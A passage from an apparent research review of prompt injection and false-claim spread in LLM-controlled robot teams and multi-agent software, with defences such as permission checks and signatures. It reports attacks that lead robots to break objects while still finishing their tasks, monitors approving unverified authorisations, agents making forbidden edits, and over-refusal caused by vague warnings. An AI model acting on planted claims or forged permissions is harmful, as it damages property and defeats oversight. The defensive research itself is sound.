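Huang and colleagues attribute the handoff results to the information a handoff requires. A robot told that the next zone needs attention can go there without further information. To pass on an item, it needs evidence of what the item is, which robot can carry it and whether somebody approved the transfer. An unsupported claim includes none of that evidence, and each request for it gives the team another chance to stop the claim.

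The figures for each stage support this. For an outside attacker facing the planner-first design, endorsement ranged from 30.6% to 38.4%, depending on the prompt. In the three peer messaging tasks, it was above 90%. The activation rate was about 59%, compared with 100% on the planner-first patrol. Robots took up about 42% of the deliveries that contained the claim.

The comparison with patrol is useful because both tasks used the same communication design and models. Endorsement in secure handoff was low with both prompts, which suggests that the safety rules are not the main source of the resistance. Robots without the rules could still inspect items, and their job involved checking them, which may have been enough to make them ask for more evidence than a visitor's claim.

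Another possible explanation is that the claims written for this task were less convincing than those written for patrol. Running the handoff again without the inspect action would have helped to decide between the two explanations, but Huang and colleagues did not do this.

The need for evidence also slowed the claim more than it stopped it. Under the planner-first design, an average of 6.6 to 7.6 of the eight robots had taken up an outside attacker's claim by the end of a run with the rules. The attacker prepares a separate attempt for each of the 12 unsafe action slots. If each attempt independently had a 30.6% chance of endorsement, at least one would be endorsed in about 99% of runs.

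This obstacle did little to stop an inside attacker under the planner-first design. In both tasks, robots responded to every message from the controlled robot, and 94.7% to 100% of those messages led to an action, another message or forwarding. The obstacle was more effective with the planner in the loop, where only 38.7% to 45.4% of the controlled robot's handoff messages had such an effect, compared with at least 87.7% of its patrol messages.

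A handoff robot can look at the item, but the text-only agents in *When Truth Is Distributed* could only weigh one account against another. They had to work out an object's final location from the moves each had seen. When all of them were honest, a majority found the right place in 72.5% of runs. When one important witness lied, that fell to 14.2%, even though another witness had seen the last move and reported it truthfully. The models were GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5, all newer than those in the robot teams.

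### Why the first violation came in round 1

If the need for evidence slows unsafe claims, it is surprising how quickly the first violation arrived. The table shows the average round of the first violation in the outside attacks:

| | Planner first, no rules | Planner first, rules | Planner in the loop, no rules | Planner in the loop, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1 | 1 | 2 | 46.4 |
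| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 47 | 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 39.8 |

With the planner first, all three models had a violation in round 1, with and without the rules. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that one exposed robot can cause immediate harm, even when wider spread takes longer.

Round 1 is the attacker's opening message to the entry robot, before any teammate has received anything, so the entry robot must have committed the violation itself. It most likely wrote a false record, which counts as a violation in this task as soon as it is written.

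This also explains the apparent conflict with the low endorsement rate. Endorsement measures how teammates respond after the entry robot has written its message. The evidence requirement restrained the teammates but did not stop the entry robot from making a false record.

GPT-4o's totals fit this reading. With the rules and the planner first, its teams averaged two violations per run, all of which seem to have had the lowest weight, as the entry robot's own violations do. The number of slots falls from 12 to 10 when the scoring leaves out a controlled robot, so each entry robot may have two slots. If so, the entry robot could have committed all the violations and its teammates none, though the published figures don't prove this.

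It would also explain why the outside attacker scored higher than the inside attacker against these teams, 0.17 to 0.04, because a false record counts if the entry robot makes it but not if the attacker's own robot does.

The harm from a false record in round 1 depends on what uses the record. It may do no damage if another robot has to inspect the battery before the transfer. But if a storeroom door opens as soon as an approval appears, the record's slow spread afterwards does little to limit the harm.

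With the planner in use, adding the rules delayed the first violation from round 2 to about round 46 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and round 40 for Qwen3. The planner alone caused almost no delay for these two models. GPT-4o's first violation came earlier with the rules, at round 30 instead of round 47, but this difference means little because the round 30 figure comes from a single violation.

### When the safety rules worked

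The best evidence for the rules in this task comes from GPT-4o, the most capable of the three models. It refused every open request in the local test, and GPT-4o teammates rarely accepted an inside attacker's false reports under the planner-first design. Capability doesn't fully explain these results, because the same model with the same kind of prompt did badly against an outside attacker in the escort task. The handoff rules had the advantage of referring to things a robot could inspect, but the experiments don't isolate that advantage because the two tasks also used different communication designs.

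Newer models seem inclined to check each other's claims. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) put three software agents in a shared code repository with a message board. The team was either GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, or three copies of Sol. When one agent posted a diagnosis, the others usually inspected the code before they endorsed it or changed course. Nobody had planted false claims in these team runs, so they show that the agents tend to check, but not that they would resist an attack.

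One of the models had more trouble with false claims of permission. In a separate test with single agents, Zhang added a forged authorisation to edit a protected file. Sol made the forbidden edit in two of seven runs when it had a full set of editing tools, although it never did so merely because another agent had. Fable never made the edit. An agent can check a diagnosis by opening the file, but it can't check a sentence granting permission that way.

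The battery example has the same weak point, because a robot can inspect the battery but not the authority behind an approval. A builder can reduce the problem by making approvals inspectable too, for instance by keeping them in a register that robots can query but not edit. *PCM* proposes something similar for software agents. A separate service outside the agent's control records the agent's tool calls, and each message includes the log entries that support its claims. Such a log could prove that robot 2 had inspected robot 5, but not that robot 5 was still empty ten minutes later.

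Robots also have to keep inspecting when nothing has gone wrong for a while. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured this in a survival game where checking a teammate's work cost a coin and trusting a wrong answer could be fatal. With a teammate who was always right, four capable models cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85% compared with copies that remembered nothing between games. GPT-5.1 went from 2.8 checks per game to 0.4. Checking less usually helped, and the model that never stopped checking lost mostly through indecision. But an inside attacker who controlled a robot with a good record would also benefit from the reduced checking.

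Checking everything is not always practical either. In the warehouse fleet experiment from *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems*, simple methods that sent robots to inspect every supposed obstacle before resuming their deliveries caused more extra travel than believing the false report, in every condition with a reported comparison. Checking at a handoff requires less extra travel, because the two robots have to meet anyway and the item is already there. The builder could have ordinary software refuse any transfer unless both the item and the carrier have been inspected recently. Huang and colleagues tested a milder measure on this task, software that labels unverified claims, and it reduced violations further.

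## A household kitchen: several robots controlled through one shared prompt

In purely central planning, one model reads every robot's observations together and then chooses every robot's action. Huang and colleagues did not test this arrangement because the robots never message each other, but a claim can still reach a second robot through the shared model. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) tested it in a simulated kitchen.

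They did not test a safety prompt or any software that filters what the model reads, so their results can't show what written safety rules prevent. The results are still relevant to how a model comes to give text in its prompt enough authority to move a robot, and a safety prompt has to counteract such text.

### One model call for the whole team

Orozco, Navak and colleagues (2024), in *LLaMAR*, describe the planning system that the kitchen experiment used. In their example, two robots called Alice and Bob have to put groceries in a fridge. A module called the Planner breaks the job into subtasks, such as moving the tomato to the fridge. The Actor then picks an action for each robot, perhaps sending Alice to the tomato and Bob to the lettuce. After the robots have moved, the Verifier judges which subtasks are complete. Each module is a call to a language model with its own prompt. (A fourth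 module works out why an action failed, but the code that Nagaraja and colleagues ran leaves it out.)

The Actor's prompt gives the task, then Alice's observations and recent actions, then Bob's, then the list of subtasks and a memory that the whole team shares. The model replies with one action for each robot. This helps when, for example, Alice is blocking a cabinet that Bob needs, because the model has information about both robots and can move Alice out of the way. The drawback is that everything Alice observes is also in the prompt when the model chooses Bob's action.

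Nagaraja and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to control up to three robots in 252 trials in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms, with a limit of 30 steps per run. In the team trials, the robots had to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge. The attacker's text combined a false claim about a mug and an egg with an instruction to break them, so, as in the May 2026 robot experiments, the results don't separate the effect of the claim from that of the instruction. The text appeared either in the task instruction or in one robot's observations, as if the robot had read a notice in the room.

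In tests with a single robot, both the placement and the wording of the text mattered. A bare order got the robot to break 50% of the target objects when it was in the task instruction, but only 20% when it was among the observations. With three more persuasive wordings, the results for the two placements differed by at most 10 percentage points. This fits the argument in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) that models judge where text comes from by how it sounds, not by its label.

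The text was still more effective in the task instruction than in the observations when the harmful job was longer. For a job with four dependent steps, the robot completed an average of 45% of the steps when the text was in the task instruction and 15% when it was in the observations. Nagaraja and colleagues say this is because the Planner turns the task instruction into subtasks, while only the Actor receives the observations. But the Planner prompt that Orozco and colleagues published includes the observations, and in a later test Nagaraja and colleagues found harmful subtasks that came from Alice's observations. The reason for the difference is therefore unclear.

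### The text spread from the first robot to the second, but not back

In the team trials below, the attacker's text appeared in only one robot's observations. A robot counts as acting on the text if it took at least one harmful action.

| Team | Robot with the text | Other robots that acted on it | Task finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob | None | None | 2 of 5 runs |
| Alice, Bob | Alice | Bob in 5 of 5 runs | 3 of 5 runs |
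| Alice, Bob | Bob | Alice in 0 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 runs |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | None | None | 2 of 5 runs |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | Alice | Bob in 3 of 5 runs, Charlie in 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 runs |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | Charlie | Alice and Bob in 0 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 runs |

With two robots, Bob acted on text in Alice's observations in all five runs, while text in Bob's observations never affected Alice. When Nagaraja and colleagues repeated the condition with text in Alice's observations for a later comparison, Bob acted on it in three of five runs, bringing the total to eight of ten.

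The evidence that the direction of spread matters is stronger than the evidence for how much it matters. If direction made no difference, a split of five runs to none would occur less than 1% of the time, and the three-robot team showed the same pattern. But spread from Bob to Alice may still be possible, since seeing none in five runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 45%.

### Does the order of the prompt explain it?

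Nagaraja and colleagues attribute the one-way spread to the order of the prompt. Alice's observations come first, so the model has already read any text in them when it chooses Bob's action. When the text is in Bob's observations, they argue, the model writes Alice's action before it reaches the text. They conclude that earlier content has a privileged position in a prompt and advise builders to put robots that handle untrusted input last.

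The second half of this explanation doesn't fit the prompt that Orozco and colleagues published. In that prompt, all the robots' observations come before the reply, and a language model processes the whole prompt before it starts its answer. Unless the kitchen experiment used a different format, the model had processed Bob's observations before it wrote Alice's action.

Another explanation is that the model tends to give extra work to a robot later in the list. When both robots' observations contained the text, Bob averaged 7.2 harmful actions per run and Alice 2.4. Bob may also have had more time to spare, because in the three-robot team without an attack, Alice averaged 19.8 actions on the groceries and Bob 13.4. If this explanation is right, Bob gets the harmful job whichever robot's observations contain the text, and the attack only seems to spread from Alice to Bob when the text is in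 Alice's observations. An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing the order of the observations while keeping the order in which the model writes the actions. Nagaraja and colleagues did not run this experiment or test text in the middle robot's observations.

Results from software agents are also evidence against a general rule that earlier text has more influence. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) put identical harmful instructions in different places that an agent would read while working. In 1,440 runs that varied the order in which GPT-5.4 read four workplace applications, the agent followed the instructions 3.5% to 6.8% of the time, and the order had no clear effect. The kind of place mattered more. In coding tasks, GPT-5.4 followed the instructions 2.6 times as often when they were in a documentation file as when they were in a code or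 data file. Within a single file or message, instructions were most effective at the end, although the difference was small in coding tasks.

Those agents read their sources one at a time over many steps, whereas the Actor gets everything at once, so the two experiments are not directly comparable. Still, the advice to put untrusted robots last is based on one system and a doubtful mechanism, so builders should test it before relying on it.

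### How the harmful work went to the robot with clean input

When the text appeared in Alice's observations, Alice averaged 0.6 harmful actions per run and Bob averaged 2.0. Alice mostly kept working on the groceries, averaging 23.6 actions on that assigned task. Bob also turned to the target objects sooner, at step 6 in the median run, while Alice did so at step 12. Nagaraja and colleagues call this delegation because the model read the text in one robot's observations and assigned most of the resulting work to another.

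This would mislead anyone investigating the damage. Suppose a supervisor finds the broken mug, learns from the action log that Bob broke it, and takes Bob out of service. Bob's observations contain nothing unusual, and the robot whose observations contain the text appears to be working normally. To find the source, the supervisor needs a record that links each action to the inputs that led to it, including those from other robots. Nagaraja and colleagues recommend such tracing but did not build it. In the patrol example, a false report left a trail of messages between robots, but here the link exists only inside a single model call.

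When the text was in Bob's observations, the model assigned harmful actions only to Bob, an average of 6.6. Alice did more of the assigned task than usual, taking 22.4 actions per run instead of 16.6. The paper describes this as Alice detecting that a teammate is underperforming. A simpler explanation is that the groceries were still on the counter and the model had only Alice left to assign to them. The team didn't finish the task in any of the five runs.

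### When the task and the attack both succeed

Nagaraja and colleagues sorted the runs by whether the robots finished their task and whether the attack achieved its goal. In a "both completed" run, the robots put the food in the fridge and also did what the attacker wanted. This happened in 13 of the 30 team runs with an attack (43.3%), compared with 10 of 80 (12.5%) in the main single-robot tests.

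The paper seems to count an attack as successful even if the robots broke only one of the two objects. In the five runs with the text in Alice's observations, the team broke 8 of the 10 target objects, yet all five runs count as successful attacks. The 43.3% is therefore the share of runs in which the team finished its task and broke at least one of the two objects.

Many systems judge a robot team by whether it finished the job. In this kitchen, that means checking whether the bread, lettuce and tomato are in the fridge, but not whether the mug is intact. The completion rate wouldn't have revealed the attack either, because the robots finished the task in nearly the same proportion of runs with an attack (13 of 30) as without one (4 of 10). An extra robot probably helps to hide the damage, because one can put the groceries away while the other breaks things.

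A completion check works better when the damage affects something the task needs. In one single-robot test, the mug was among the items to put away. The robot broke it in 19 of 20 runs, always before trying to put it away, and never finished the task. In another test, the robot had to slice an egg, which it broke first in 19 of 20 runs. But AI2-THOR lets a robot slice a broken egg, so five of the 20 runs still counted as finished.

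Checking actions as well as results would close much of this gap, since a robot doesn't need to break anything to put food in a fridge. Nagaraja and colleagues propose flagging actions that the task doesn't require. This would be harder for an open-ended job such as clearing a table.

### A separate model call for each robot

If the spread happens because one call contains everyone's observations, an obvious fix is to split the call. Nagaraja and colleagues changed the Actor so that it made one call per robot, with only that robot's observations and state in the prompt. The Planner, the Verifier, the subtask list and the memory remained shared. They then compared the two versions with the text in Alice's observations:

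| | One shared call | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which Bob acted on the text | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harmful actions per run, Bob | 3.4 | 0 |
| Harmful actions per run, Alice | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| Target objects broken | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Runs with the task finished | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

With separate calls, spread to Bob fell from 60% to 0%. That difference of three runs could be chance by itself. But with the earlier runs included, Bob acted on the text in 8 of 10 runs with a shared call and none of the 5 with separate calls, which is very unlikely to be chance. In a three-robot team with separate calls, neither Bob nor Charlie acted on the text in any of five runs.

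Alice still acted on the text, because it was in Alice's own prompt. The model could not pass the job to Bob, so it had Alice break the objects, and the team broke half of the targets. When Nagaraja and colleagues put the text in both robots' observations, Bob acted on it in every run with either version. Separate calls therefore limit how far an attack spreads but don't help any robot recognise one.

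With separate calls, however, a team of five needs five Actor calls per step instead of one, and each robot's call no longer includes what its teammates see at that moment. Sharing those observations was the main reason for planning centrally. The paper doesn't report any attack-free runs with separate calls, so it is unknown how much coordination suffers.

### The assigned task as an anchor

With separate calls, Bob surprisingly took no harmful actions, even though the Planner was still reading Alice's observations. In three of the five runs, the Planner added harmful subtasks to the shared list, which was in Bob's prompt, but Bob carried on with the groceries each time. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this to Bob's task instruction, which was still to put the food in the fridge. They call the instruction an anchor because Bob followed it when the subtasks contradicted it.

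They then tried 11 other texts in Alice's observations, running each once. All of them influenced the Planner, and four replaced its plan completely, but Bob never took a harmful action. In one run Bob stopped handling food for a while, so the anchor prevented damage but did not always keep the work going. In a later test, misleading content that built up in the team's shared memory weakened the anchor, and Bob broke an object in 1 of 5 runs.

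The task instruction can't be the whole explanation, because it was also in the prompt when one call controlled both robots, and Bob still broke things. With separate calls, it was in Alice's prompt, and Alice broke things too. The harmful request reached Bob in a different form in each setup. In a shared call, the model read the false claim that seemed to justify breaking the objects. With separate calls, Bob's prompt mostly contained a bare subtask that had nothing to do with the food. This reading fits the single-robot tests, where a bare order among the observations had little effect. The task instruction may therefore work well against an unexplained order but poorly against a false reason.

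The task instruction's authority also depends on who can write it. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 followed their harmful text in every coding run for four of seven goals when the text was part of the user's request. When the text was in a data file, the highest rate for any goal was 30%. An attacker who can edit the task instruction gains the authority that protected Bob. Nagaraja and colleagues recommend that no other part of the system be able to change the instruction.

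A safety rule that the software repeats in every robot's prompt might work as a second anchor. The kitchen experiment didn't test this because its robots had no such rule, but the patrol and escort results suggest that a rule can fail when a false claim makes the forbidden action look justified.

### One small model in one kitchen

Most conditions had five runs, so a single run moves a result by 20 percentage points. Every run took place in the same kitchen, and all the team runs had the same grocery task. The team runs also used wordings that Nagaraja and colleagues picked partly because they had worked well on one robot. The attack rates therefore don't estimate how often an arbitrary false notice would succeed.

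GPT-4o-mini was also a small, old model by August 2026, which could affect the results. In tool-use tests by Guo and colleagues, fixed attack text worked on GPT-4o 43.6% of the time. On GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, it worked in 0% to 2.6% of tests, depending on the kind of task. But on Gemini 3.1 Pro the range was 19.3% to 67.0%, so a newer model isn't necessarily safer. Testing with fixed text can also make a model look safer than it is. In one comparison, standard attack texts never worked on GPT-5.4, but text that Guo and colleagues had optimised against GPT-4o worked in 33.3% of tests. All these tests used software agents that read harmful instructions, so the figures may not apply to robots that read false claims.

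### Text inserted directly and text read by a camera

LLaMAR has no software for reading signs, so Nagaraja and colleagues inserted the signs' text directly into a robot's list of observations. They consider their rates an upper bound, because a real camera would misread or miss some signs.

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested printed notes in photographs of a real robot's workspace, where models had to plan how to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. The notes misled GPT-4o in 27.0% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4% and Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.0%, so notes can work through a camera, at least with still images and one robot. A prompt telling the models to disregard text in the scene was 75% to 100% effective, depending on the model. This makes the lack of a defensive prompt in the kitchen experiment a more serious gap.

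In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), Chang, Xue and colleagues found that models with good text recognition often left visible text, including helpful warnings, out of their plans. A notice in the observation list reaches the model already as text, so the model may give it more weight than the same notice on a wall.

Ignoring all visible text isn't safe either, because a kitchen robot should heed a sign saying the microwave is out of use. Chang and colleagues point out that a camera image has no provenance, since a genuine warning and a planted one both reach the model as pixels.

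## Teams of software agents: written warnings get lost or cost cooperation

Researchers have found similar failures in teams of software agents, which are language models that exchange text while they process payments, edit files or plan research. These experiments involve no robots, so applying the results to robot teams is an inference. It relies on one shared feature, that a model decides what to do after reading text another model wrote. Robots can look at their surroundings and mostly exchange short reports, so the percentages will not carry over. The software experiments are still useful because they tested an instruction to demand verification, which the robot experiments left out, and measured how much general safety warnings reduce agents' willingness to help each other.

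### How a claim loses its warning

Suppose robot 1 reports, "Zone B looks clear, but I have not checked the east end." The message log grows too long, so a model shortens it, and robot 2 reads only "Zone B clear". Without any attack on the team, the claim has lost its verification status, the record of whether anyone had checked it.

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, calls this failure "verification-status laundering" and measured its effect on safety monitors. A monitor is a language model that reads a proposed action and a note from earlier agents, then approves or refuses the action. Hu wrote 40 risky actions that would be acceptable with real authorisation, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a data dashboard, and paired each one with four versions of the note. Four of the eleven monitors approved the risky actions at these rates:

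| What the note contained | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No claim of authorisation | 24.3% | 75.1% | 39.5% | 91.7% |
| An agent's claim of authorisation, labelled unverified | 5.2% | 8.9% | 6.0% | 100% |
| The bare claim, without the label | 60.1% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| The claim, labelled verified | 60.9% | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |

When Hu removed the label, Llama-3.1-8B's approval rate rose from 5% to 60%, and Qwen2.5-14B's from 9% to 98%. Both models approved almost as often with the bare claim as with one labelled verified. The monitors seem to have treated a claim as checked unless the note indicated otherwise.

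The jump on Qwen2.5-14B makes the claim look more persuasive than it was. That model approved 75% of the risky actions when the note didn't mention authorisation, so the bare claim added only 22 percentage points. The label had made the model more cautious, which accounts for most of the jump. On Llama-3.1-8B, the bare claim added 36 points.

The bare version left out which agent had made the claim, as well as the label. But in a separate test, naming the source was a poor substitute for the label. Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of risky actions when the note attributed the claim to the requester, compared with 16% when it labelled the claim unverified. This is relevant to robots because their messages normally carry the sender's name, which could look like a safeguard.

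A label also helps only if the monitor heeds it. Six of the eleven monitors approved most of the risky actions even though the label was visible, and Mistral-7B approved all of them. Claims made approval more likely even when labelled unverified in ATBench, a separate set of tests for agents that use software tools. On 250 unsafe requests, average approval across nine models was 53% with no claim, 63% with a labelled claim and 74% with the same claim unlabelled.

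### Ordinary handoffs remove the label

Hu then tested whether agents lose the label in normal work. When models summarised notes, 10% to 13% of the summaries lost the label's meaning. When models compressed notes for storage in memory, 36% to 90% of the compressed notes lost it, depending on the model. Two stronger models rated the results and counted a paraphrase such as "this has not been verified" as keeping the label. Memory notes probably did worse because they have to be short, and a qualification is easy to cut.

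In the full pipeline, one agent proposed an action with the label attached, a small model summarised the proposal, a second model compressed the summary, and a monitor decided whether to approve the action. Three monitors approved 57% to 81% of the risky actions this way, compared with at most 5% when they read the labelled note directly.

However, the label made the monitors cautious about everything without making them good at telling risky actions from safe ones. Hu also included 16 safe requests, and with the label attached, the monitors refused between 47% and all of them. The chain removed that caution, and the monitors then refused none of the safe requests.

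The loss of the label probably explains only part of the pipeline result. The chain removed the warning label from 15 of the 40 risky notes, and in 11 of those it also removed the claim of authorisation, leaving little more than the request. The rewritten notes were shorter and more assertive, which could raise approval by itself. The four-version test is therefore better evidence for the effect of a missing label, while the pipeline is more useful for showing that a chain of agents can remove one.

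### Why a caveat at the end loses force

When Hu replaced the small summariser with a better one, Llama-3.1-8B, the share of notes that kept wording about verification rose from 59% to 98%. Approval of risky actions fell by only about 10 points, to 48% on one monitor and 43% on another.

The better summaries often stated the authorisation as a fact and moved the caveat to the end, as in "is authorized and within policy. Verification not available." In the original note, the authorisation was an agent's unverified claim, but the caveat in the summary could refer to a missing document or an offline system. To refuse the action, the monitor has to infer that the second sentence undermines the first. A robot given the message "Zone B is clear. Inspection pending." has the same difficulty, since the inspection could be routine and unrelated to people in the zone.

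Hu tested placement by adding the same label either beside the claim or at the end of the note. Qwen2.5-7B approved 99% of the actions when the label was at the end and 57% when it was beside the claim. The difference was 20 points on Qwen2.5-14B and only 5 on Llama-3.1-8B. Each figure comes from four notes, so this is only tentative evidence about placement.

Storing the status in a separate field of the message does not reliably protect it if a model then rewrites the whole message. Llama-3.1-8B preserved such a field in only 10% of its summaries, although it preserved the same warning in ordinary prose every time. Qwen2.5-7B preserved the field in more than 80% of summaries, but the prose in about a quarter or less. Hu therefore recommends that software carry the status separately, attached to the specific claim, much as Huang and colleagues attached labels to robot messages.

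### Instructing a model to demand verification

Hu gave six of the monitors an added instruction to accept authorisation only if someone had explicitly verified it, and otherwise to refuse or escalate, whoever made the claim. This is the closest equivalent to a prompt instructing robots not to act on unverified claims.

The instruction worked on Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-7B, where removing the label no longer raised approval. It backfired on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where removing the label made a bigger difference than it had without the instruction. Llama-3.1-8B became much more likely to refuse legitimate requests, including ones whose authorisation was described as verified in the notes. Hu concludes that the instruction does not reliably fix the problem across models.

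All six were small open models, which may struggle with a rule that depends on the exact status of a claim. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result with larger models. In one example, a reviewer finds that nobody has approved sending a document to a vendor. The handoff note still mentions the missing approval but describes it as a formality, and the next agent sends the document. Across 64 notes, nearly all similarly weakened, agents chose the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. A prompt to check for visible authorisation reduced that to 1.6%, and a stricter version reduced it to zero.

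This is the strongest evidence for a prompt among these studies, but the design favoured the prompt in two ways. An approval was missing in every task, so an agent that refused everything would have had a perfect score. The original prompt also told agents to treat the note as authoritative and not to let caveats stop them. The 85.2% therefore shows what agents do when told to trust the note, and the study compares two nearly opposite instructions.

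The notes also differ from an unsafe claim because they typically played down a requirement, so an agent that looked for an approval would find none. A false message that "the handoff is approved" gives a robot what looks like the approval it was told to check for.

The prompt did not fix the notes either. Even after the agents began refusing, 95.3% of the notes still did not present the missing approval as a reason to stop, so another agent without the prompt could make the same mistake. When Sun and colleagues restored the full description to the notes, including who could give approval and what to do in the meantime, forbidden actions fell to zero without any change to the prompt.

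Summaries can also add restrictions that never existed. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) studied agents that summarise their own work before a fresh copy of the model takes over. Two models invented restrictions in 1.2% and 2.4% of their summaries, and false permissions in 0.1% and 1.3%. In one case, the software rejected an agent's request to publish in the wrong place. The agent wrote in its summary that publishing needed approval, so the next copy asked for approval it didn't need.

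Chu replaced a vague sentence in the prompt, "Some actions need approval," with one that explained where approval requirements come from. On new tasks, the share of summaries containing invented restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and the agents still asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before. Vague warnings may therefore cause some of the excessive caution that people attribute to safety prompts in general.

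### Safety instructions in a simulated laboratory

*Multi-Agent Security Tax*, which Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) presented at the AAAI conference, is the best-known measurement of how much such caution reduces cooperation in a team. The researchers simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven software agents, including a manager, several specialists and one agent that could run code to control the equipment. After the agents had begun a normal project, the researchers sent malicious instructions to one of the specialists. The attack succeeded if the instructions, which agents often reworded as they passed them on, led an agent to start a reaction that would destroy the laboratory.

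The researchers tested two safety instructions. One told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the other also told them to act against the spread of those messages. They compared these with two "vaccines", false memories placed at the start of an agent's history. One showed the agent refusing a malicious request, and the other also showed it warning the other agents. The attacks in these memories were different from the ones in the test.

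To measure cooperation, the researchers gave individual agents requests that were unusual but harmless and counted how many they accepted. The averages over five OpenAI models were as follows:

| Defence | Simulations in which the attack failed | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction to be wary | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction to resist actively | 87.8% | 60.7% |
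| Memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Memory of resisting actively | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Each instruction cut successful attacks roughly in half, from 42 in 180 simulations to 23 with one and 22 with the other. But agents with the instructions refused about 40% to 48% of the harmless requests, up from 13%. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o changed the most. With either instruction, it stopped every attack, but its acceptance of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 26.1% or 16.7%.

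According to the paper's abstract, the defences tend to reduce collaboration. The instructions did, but on average the vaccines did not. This may be because a remembered example teaches an agent to recognise one kind of behaviour, while a general warning makes anything unusual look suspicious. But the vaccines were less consistent across models. The memory of refusing did not help GPT-4o-mini, which failed in half of the simulations with or without it. The best vaccine's small advantage over the instructions is also well within the margin of error.

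Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that accepting odd requests is an imperfect measure of cooperation. They did not test whether the laboratory finished its research, and an agent that questions a strange request may still do routine work well. In the main robot experiment, the safety rules barely changed the score for harmless actions. Those rules named specific forbidden actions, and the harmless requests were ordinary. The loss of cooperation in the laboratory may therefore come from telling agents to be suspicious in general. That would also fit the way Hu's label made monitors refuse safe requests.

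The laboratory study is now mainly of historical interest, because its models date from 2024 and its attacks were instructions to do harm, which newer models may recognise more easily. Later work suggests that the trade-off isn't fixed. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), attack success varied up to 3.8-fold between team designs with similar or better accuracy on ordinary tasks. In *ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026), a software filter at each handoff did not reduce accuracy on 30 maths problems, but reworded attacks still got past it.

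Less cooperation can also be an improvement. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave agents separate jobs in a shared code repository. An agent that needed a change to someone else's file had to ask a reviewer. When the reviewer was unavailable, agents made the changes for each other in 58.8% of runs on the main benchmark, although nobody had told them to help and they shared no reward. On tasks with a hidden trap, 43.7% of the completed favours harmed an absent team, even though a safe alternative always existed. Every agent stayed within its own file permissions. In a robot team, the equivalent would be accepting an item from a teammate because the robot that approves handoffs isn't responding.

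### Checking actions against the original request

If written limits are gradually lost as agents pass work along, software can keep them somewhere else. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 600 office tasks without an attacker. In a typical task, the user asks the agents to prepare a batch of vendor payments but reserves the right to issue them. The agents have tools for both preparing and issuing the payments.

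Teams organised under supervisors took a forbidden action in 11.7% of tasks, compared with 0.7% for teams of equals and 0.4% for a single agent. By contrast, in the robot results, a planner in the loop was safer than one that made only an opening plan. The difference probably arises because a planner can stop a robot's false report on its way up, while a supervisor can lose a user's restriction on its way down when rewording the task for the agents below. The robots in the main experiment had the rules in their own prompts, which protected them from this kind of loss.

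The choice of models also mattered. Teams made up only of GPT-5.6 Sol lost track of the user's limits in 44.7% of runs but rarely crossed them. When Sol supervised copies of the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, the teams took forbidden actions in 24.9% of tasks, compared with 1.0% when Sol did all the work under the same supervisor designs. A strong planner directing robots with small onboard models would be a similar arrangement.

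Xu and colleagues compared two checks that run outside the agents. In one, a separate model turned the user's request into a list of permissions at the start, and software compared every action with that list. This reduced forbidden actions in every model configuration, and task completion fell by only 1.6 percentage points overall. In the other, each agent passed the permissions to the next and could narrow them but not widen them. That stopped every forbidden action, but agents narrowed the permissions so much that completion fell by up to 36.3 points. The first check worked better because nothing that happened during the handoffs could change the list. (When either check called for the user's confirmation, the main experiment granted it automatically, so a real user might have prevented more.)

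### Proof of authorisation

A stricter approach is to ignore claims of approval in messages and check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, give the example of a $100 expense claim. An agent may pass on the message that a manager has approved it, but the payment tool pays only if it receives valid, recent signatures from the right people for that action and that expense.

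The rules for an action list every group of signers whose joint approval is sufficient. If $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of these groups, then the smallest number of signers an attacker has to control is

$$\kappa = \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} |Q|$$

When one manager's signature is enough, $\kappa$ is 1. When any two of three managers must sign, $\kappa$ is 2.

In one experiment, four models received false claims with invalid proofs. Nemotron 3 Super requested the forbidden action in 52.1% of trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%, while GPT-5.4 did so in 0.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. The tool carried out none of these requests because it is designed to reject every invalid proof, so the builder does not need to know which kind of model is making the request. After a refusal, the models received an up-to-date record of the facts and chose a safe action in all 257 cases.

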